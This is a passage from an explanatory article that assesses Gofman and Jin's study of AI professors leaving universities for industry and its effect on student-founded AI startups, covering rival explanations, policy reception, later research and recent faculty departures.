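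The other main argument for knowledge transfer is the timing of the departures. A professor who leaves four to six years before a student graduates has usually gone before the student arrives, while one who leaves later has had some time to teach the student. The earlier departures had the larger effect on the number of founders.

The pattern is much less clear for funding. Tenured departures one to three years before graduation also reduced it significantly, contrary to the draft's introduction. Gofman and Jin point out that master's programs last only a year or two, so many of these students never met the professors either. When they excluded founders with master's degrees, the effect of recent departures was no longer significant. But the estimate grew in magnitude, from −7.9 to −11.1, and lost significance because the sample shrank from 238 to 138 and the standard error more than doubled.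 So the funding results do not show that recent departures matter less.

### Rival explanations

Universities did not lose professors at random, and something else may have caused both the departures and the shortage of founders. Gofman and Jin argue that professors left mainly because industry offered far more pay, data and computing power, which has nothing to do with their students. This explains well why AI professors left in general, but the year effect already removes the general trend. A causal reading requires that which universities lost more professors, and when, was also unrelated to their students' prospects, and the pay gap does not show that.

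Gofman and Jin argue against the possibility that professors took their best students with them, turning would-be founders into employees. They reason that professors would mostly hire students they knew, so recent departures should have had the largest effect. Professors might need a few years before they could hire, but stars such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun ran large research groups from the start. Gofman and Jin also found that the money raised by professors' own startups, which could have paid for hiring students, did not significantly predict how many students became founders.

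Good applicants may also have avoided universities that had lost AI professors. To test this, Gofman and Jin collected data on 424 AI doctoral students who won prestigious fellowships early in their studies. Universities that had recently lost AI professors did not enroll significantly fewer of these students. The test covers only PhD students, who make up about a quarter of the founders. Master's students make up a third, and nobody checked whether their quality fell.

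Only 13% of AI founders stay in their university's city, and when Gofman and Jin analyzed all departures together, the effect was significant only for founders who had moved away. Founders who stayed should suffer most if the effect came from losing professors' introductions to investors, many of whom are local, or from a local downturn that hurt both the university and its graduates' companies.

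However, departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation, which drive the main result, also significantly reduced the number of local founders. At the average number of founders, a one-standard-deviation rise in these departures is associated with a fall of roughly a third in local founders and less than a tenth in other founders. This weakens the case against investor contacts or local shocks as explanations, but doesn't prove that they matter.

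Employers' demand for graduates is the alternative explanation that the study is least able to rule out. A company that hires a university's professors may also start to recruit more of its students, and students with good job offers have less reason to start a company. Gofman and Jin reply that recruiters already knew about the top ten departments, where the effect was strongest, and would not have needed four to six years to notice the others. These arguments are reasonable, but the study has no data on where graduates who did not start companies went to work.

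The economist Joshua Graff Zivin told Metz that students who do not start companies may still work in AI in other ways. If they took good jobs at Google, the fall in founders was a much smaller loss than if they never learned the subject. Gofman and Jin leave the overall effect on the economy to future research.

### Part-time departures and replacements

In his 2021 account, Gofman said that professors who split their time between a university and a company did more harm than those who left completely. He suggested that they had less attention for their students, that the university couldn't hire a full-time replacement while they stayed, and that they tended to be the most prominent people.

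Gofman and Jin also found that departures had no measurable effect on AI startup formation when the university hired a replacement with similar credentials. The effect was worse when the replacement came from a lower-ranked institution or lacked tenure. Metz had reported the finding about lower-ranked replacements in 2019.

Gofman expected the next draft to answer some of these questions, but the July 2022 draft has no separate test of either. It counts the 70 part-time departures together with the 141 complete ones. The published article's abstract does not mention part-time posts or replacements. A dean deciding whether to let a star professor work half the week at a technology company therefore has only Gofman's brief description, without the estimates behind it.

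## How the AI study was received, and what Gofman has said in public

### From first draft to prize

Cade Metz wrote about the first draft of the study in the *New York Times* in September 2019, more than four years before the final version came out. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field, cited the draft that same year. According to the author's note under Gofman's 2021 essay, the Index's 2021 edition incorporated an "AI Brain Drain index" from the paper, and policy reports by the National Security Commission on AI, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security featured the research prominently.

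Congress had set up the commission, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, to advise on AI and national security. In its interim report of November 2019, the commission warned that the brain drain from academia to industry "damages our ability to train the next generation" and steers research toward commercial problems, according to Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019). It added that cuts in federal research spending would make the problem worse. Gofman and Jin have evidence on training but not on the direction of research, because they counted founders and funding and did not study how research topics changed.

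The usual remedy in Washington was more money for research. The commission's final report asked for $40 billion to expand and democratize AI research, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The Center for a New American Security wanted federal spending on high-risk AI research to reach $25 billion by 2025 to avoid a brain drain, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. Such sums could buy universities computing power, one of the things Gofman and Jin think professors leave for, but would do less about pay. Gofman and Jin tested no policy, so their estimates cannot show that grants would keep professors at universities.

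The earliest policy reports also had only early numbers. In the *Times*, Metz reported a 13% fall in AI founders, while the July 2022 draft gives a fall of nearly 5%. That draft and the one Metz used may assume different increases in departures, but quoting the *Times* figure today probably overstates the result.

Recognition from other finance economists came last, on January 5, 2025, when the article won a Brattle Group Prize in the Distinguished Papers category at the American Finance Association's annual meeting. The prize honors outstanding corporate finance papers in the *Journal of Finance*. Jin was the first winner from a Chinese institution since the prize began in 1999, according to his business school, CKGSB (2025).

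### Growth and Big Tech

Gofman has made a larger claim in public than in the paper. In his June 2021 essay for the Simon school's blog, he argues that there is a shortage of people who understand AI well, and that the economy will grow more slowly than it could unless they pass on what they know. A professor who joins a company may produce more innovations right away, but no longer trains people who would have produced later ones. Society may therefore be "sacrificing long-term gains in growth for short-term benefits". He writes about AI as a source of growth and does not discuss its safety.

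Gofman and Jin (2021) ask only what increases entrepreneurship and helps AI startups attract venture capital, and they leave the overall effect on the economy to future research. Taken at face value, the July 2022 estimates imply that an average university that loses one tenured AI professor produces nearly one fewer AI founder across three graduating classes. To know whether growth suffers, one would have to compare that loss with what the professor invents at Google or Amazon and what the missing founder does instead.

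Some evidence on this trade-off comes from *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, the study based on Census records. After researchers moved permanently from academia to industry, they wrote 65% fewer papers a year and produced 530% more patents, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The increase in patents must start from a low base, because a mover's chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

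The study's economists think the result may be faster commercialization and weaker spread of knowledge, which is close to Gofman's view. Their data support his argument about innovation now better than his argument about future growth. Patents are a fair sign of current innovation, but a fall in published papers doesn't measure how much slower growth will be in twenty years, if it is slower at all.

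Gofman's ProMarket article *The New Challenges of Assessing Big Tech's Impact* discusses the companies that hire these professors. The largest technology companies were then facing a record wave of antitrust legislation, and he pointed to academic research on how complicated its consequences could be. His and Jin's findings illustrate this. Big companies hire professors away from universities, which seems to reduce the number of startups. But given what Jin found in his Amazon paper, a law that stopped these companies from buying startups could discourage some founders even if it helped others.

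### Specialized knowledge before and after ChatGPT

The founders in Gofman and Jin's sample graduated between 2010 and 2018, when a startup that wanted an AI product usually had to train its own model. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, founders have been able to rent one instead. If specialized knowledge mattered mainly because the tools were hard to use, losing a professor should do less damage now.

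In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) compare who started companies after ChatGPT and after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Using a 2% sample of American LinkedIn users, about 950,000 people, they tested whether people in industries more exposed to AI became more likely to found companies than people in less exposed ones.

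After 2012, exposure had almost no overall effect on the yearly probability of founding a first company. But among people who had worked in research, high exposure raised that probability by 58%, with the largest effect among those with 5 to 14 years of experience. After ChatGPT, the probability of being a founder rose by about 0.18 percentage points for researchers in highly exposed industries, with no corresponding rise among other workers. That is a small change, since about 7.3% of all workers in the sample already reported a founder's title in the late 2010s.

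The 2012 result is more useful for judging Gofman and Jin because it covers the years when their founders studied and started companies. It supports their view that AI then favored specialists over people with general skills, but it does not show that the specialists learned what they needed at university. Yan and Zhou count only experience gained after people finished their education, and their "researchers" include engineers and software developers. If the effect is largest after 5 to 14 years of work, founders probably learn a good deal of what they need on the job.

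Their definition of a founder is also loose, because it includes chief technology officers who joined a company within five years of its start. Engineers hold that job far more often than other workers do, so part of the measured rise may just be young companies hiring them.

Evidence from China partly points the other way. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) cite Gofman and Jin's study as one reason to expect that existing human capital affects how AI spreads. They divided the country into 166,156 cells of roughly five square kilometers and identified those with at least one AI patent from 2010 to 2019. Using records of more than 12 million new firms, they compared these cells with others in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release.

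The cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, a total of roughly 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country. The two groups of cells had followed similar trends before the release. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test with patents in other fields, the effect largely vanished, so general local inventiveness does not explain the extra firms.

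But few of these firms resemble the startups that Gofman and Jin studied. All the growth came from firms with less than one million yuan in registered capital, while the number of larger new firms fell. The increase was greatest in businesses that apply AI, such as retail, business services and online platforms. Founding teams were smaller, and a larger share of founders were starting their first firm. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI tools now provide knowledge that founders once had to have themselves or hire people for.

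If they are right, a founder needs less training than before. Their data can't confirm this because they cover where AI patent holders were located but not what founders knew. A founder near an AI laboratory may understand no more about AI than one across town.

A similar pattern appears in the United States. In their unfinished paper *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Chicago doctoral students Marchesi and Tang study the period from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2023. They find that the number of new firms rose more in industries where AI can help with more of the tasks.

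These results are compatible if starting a company that builds AI still takes specialized knowledge, while starting one that only uses it takes less and less. In that case, Gofman and Jin's claim probably applies to a smaller share of new companies than it did in 2018. None of the later studies follows students whose professors left, so the claim that AI founders need to learn from professors rather than on the job still rests mainly on Gofman and Jin's own data.

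### Departures since 2018

Gofman and Jin's count ends in 2018, and the flow of researchers to industry has grown since. By 2019, 68% of American AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Researchers began leaving academia at a faster rate after 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Academics also began to earn a growing share of their income from second jobs.

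The pay gap is widest at the top. In 2015 dollars, earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while those of the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Average academic salaries fell after adjusting for inflation. A researcher who moved to industry earned 63% more than a similar one who changed jobs within academia.

Young researchers who join large, established companies account for most of the increase in moves. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older colleagues, and about 70% of leavers were still at companies five years later, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Many of those who left probably had no tenure, and Gofman and Jin found no significant harm to students from untenured departures. These departures may do harm later, when universities need new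 senior professors.

It is also unclear how much departures contribute to the shortage of AI teachers. *AI Faculty Shortages*, a report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, considers three explanations: poaching by companies, a limited supply of new PhDs, and universities' slow response to the AI boom. It found little sign that poaching was the root cause.

Some universities can still hire on a large scale. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that Johns Hopkins plans more than 100 new tenure-track posts at its institute for data science and AI and has received hundreds of applications. Such hiring matters because Gofman and Jin found no measurable harm where a university replaced a professor with someone of similar standing. A department with less money may be unable to hire such a replacement. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern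 told Sternlicht that corporate research jobs can pay new PhDs up to five times the average professor's salary of $155,000.

The professors Sternlicht interviewed disagreed about whether joint appointments at a university and a company are becoming rarer. Anasse Bari of New York University thinks they are, because companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time work. If Gofman is right that part-time departures hurt students more than complete ones, a decline in joint appointments could help students.

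Leaves of absence are likely to be worse, because the professor stops teaching but the university cannot give the post to anyone else. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information listed several recent moves, according to a Chinese summary, 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois had joined Meta that month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had taken academic leave in March to go to Google DeepMind.

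Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply in 2026. Ideally, he said, professors would spend time in industry and then bring what they learned back to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry, because a university cannot offer comparable research resources. The finding that 70% of leavers remain in industry after five years suggests he is right.

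No newer count is comparable to Gofman and Jin's. *The Atlantic* roughly estimated that at least 80 current or former professors work at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. That is the number employed at one time and covers only four companies, so it can't show whether yearly departures have passed the 40 recorded in 2018.

AI companies now also recruit well beyond computer science. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs (Tiku, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). Minutes after winning the top prize in his field, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. In September, Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said she was worried about losing faculty to AI companies. Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be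 away this academic year (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

Few students of economics or political science go on to found AI startups, so the harm that Gofman and Jin measured is a poor guide to the harm these departures do. Tiku describes a concern that corporate backing could distort the economists' research. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the independent experts it needs to govern what the companies build.
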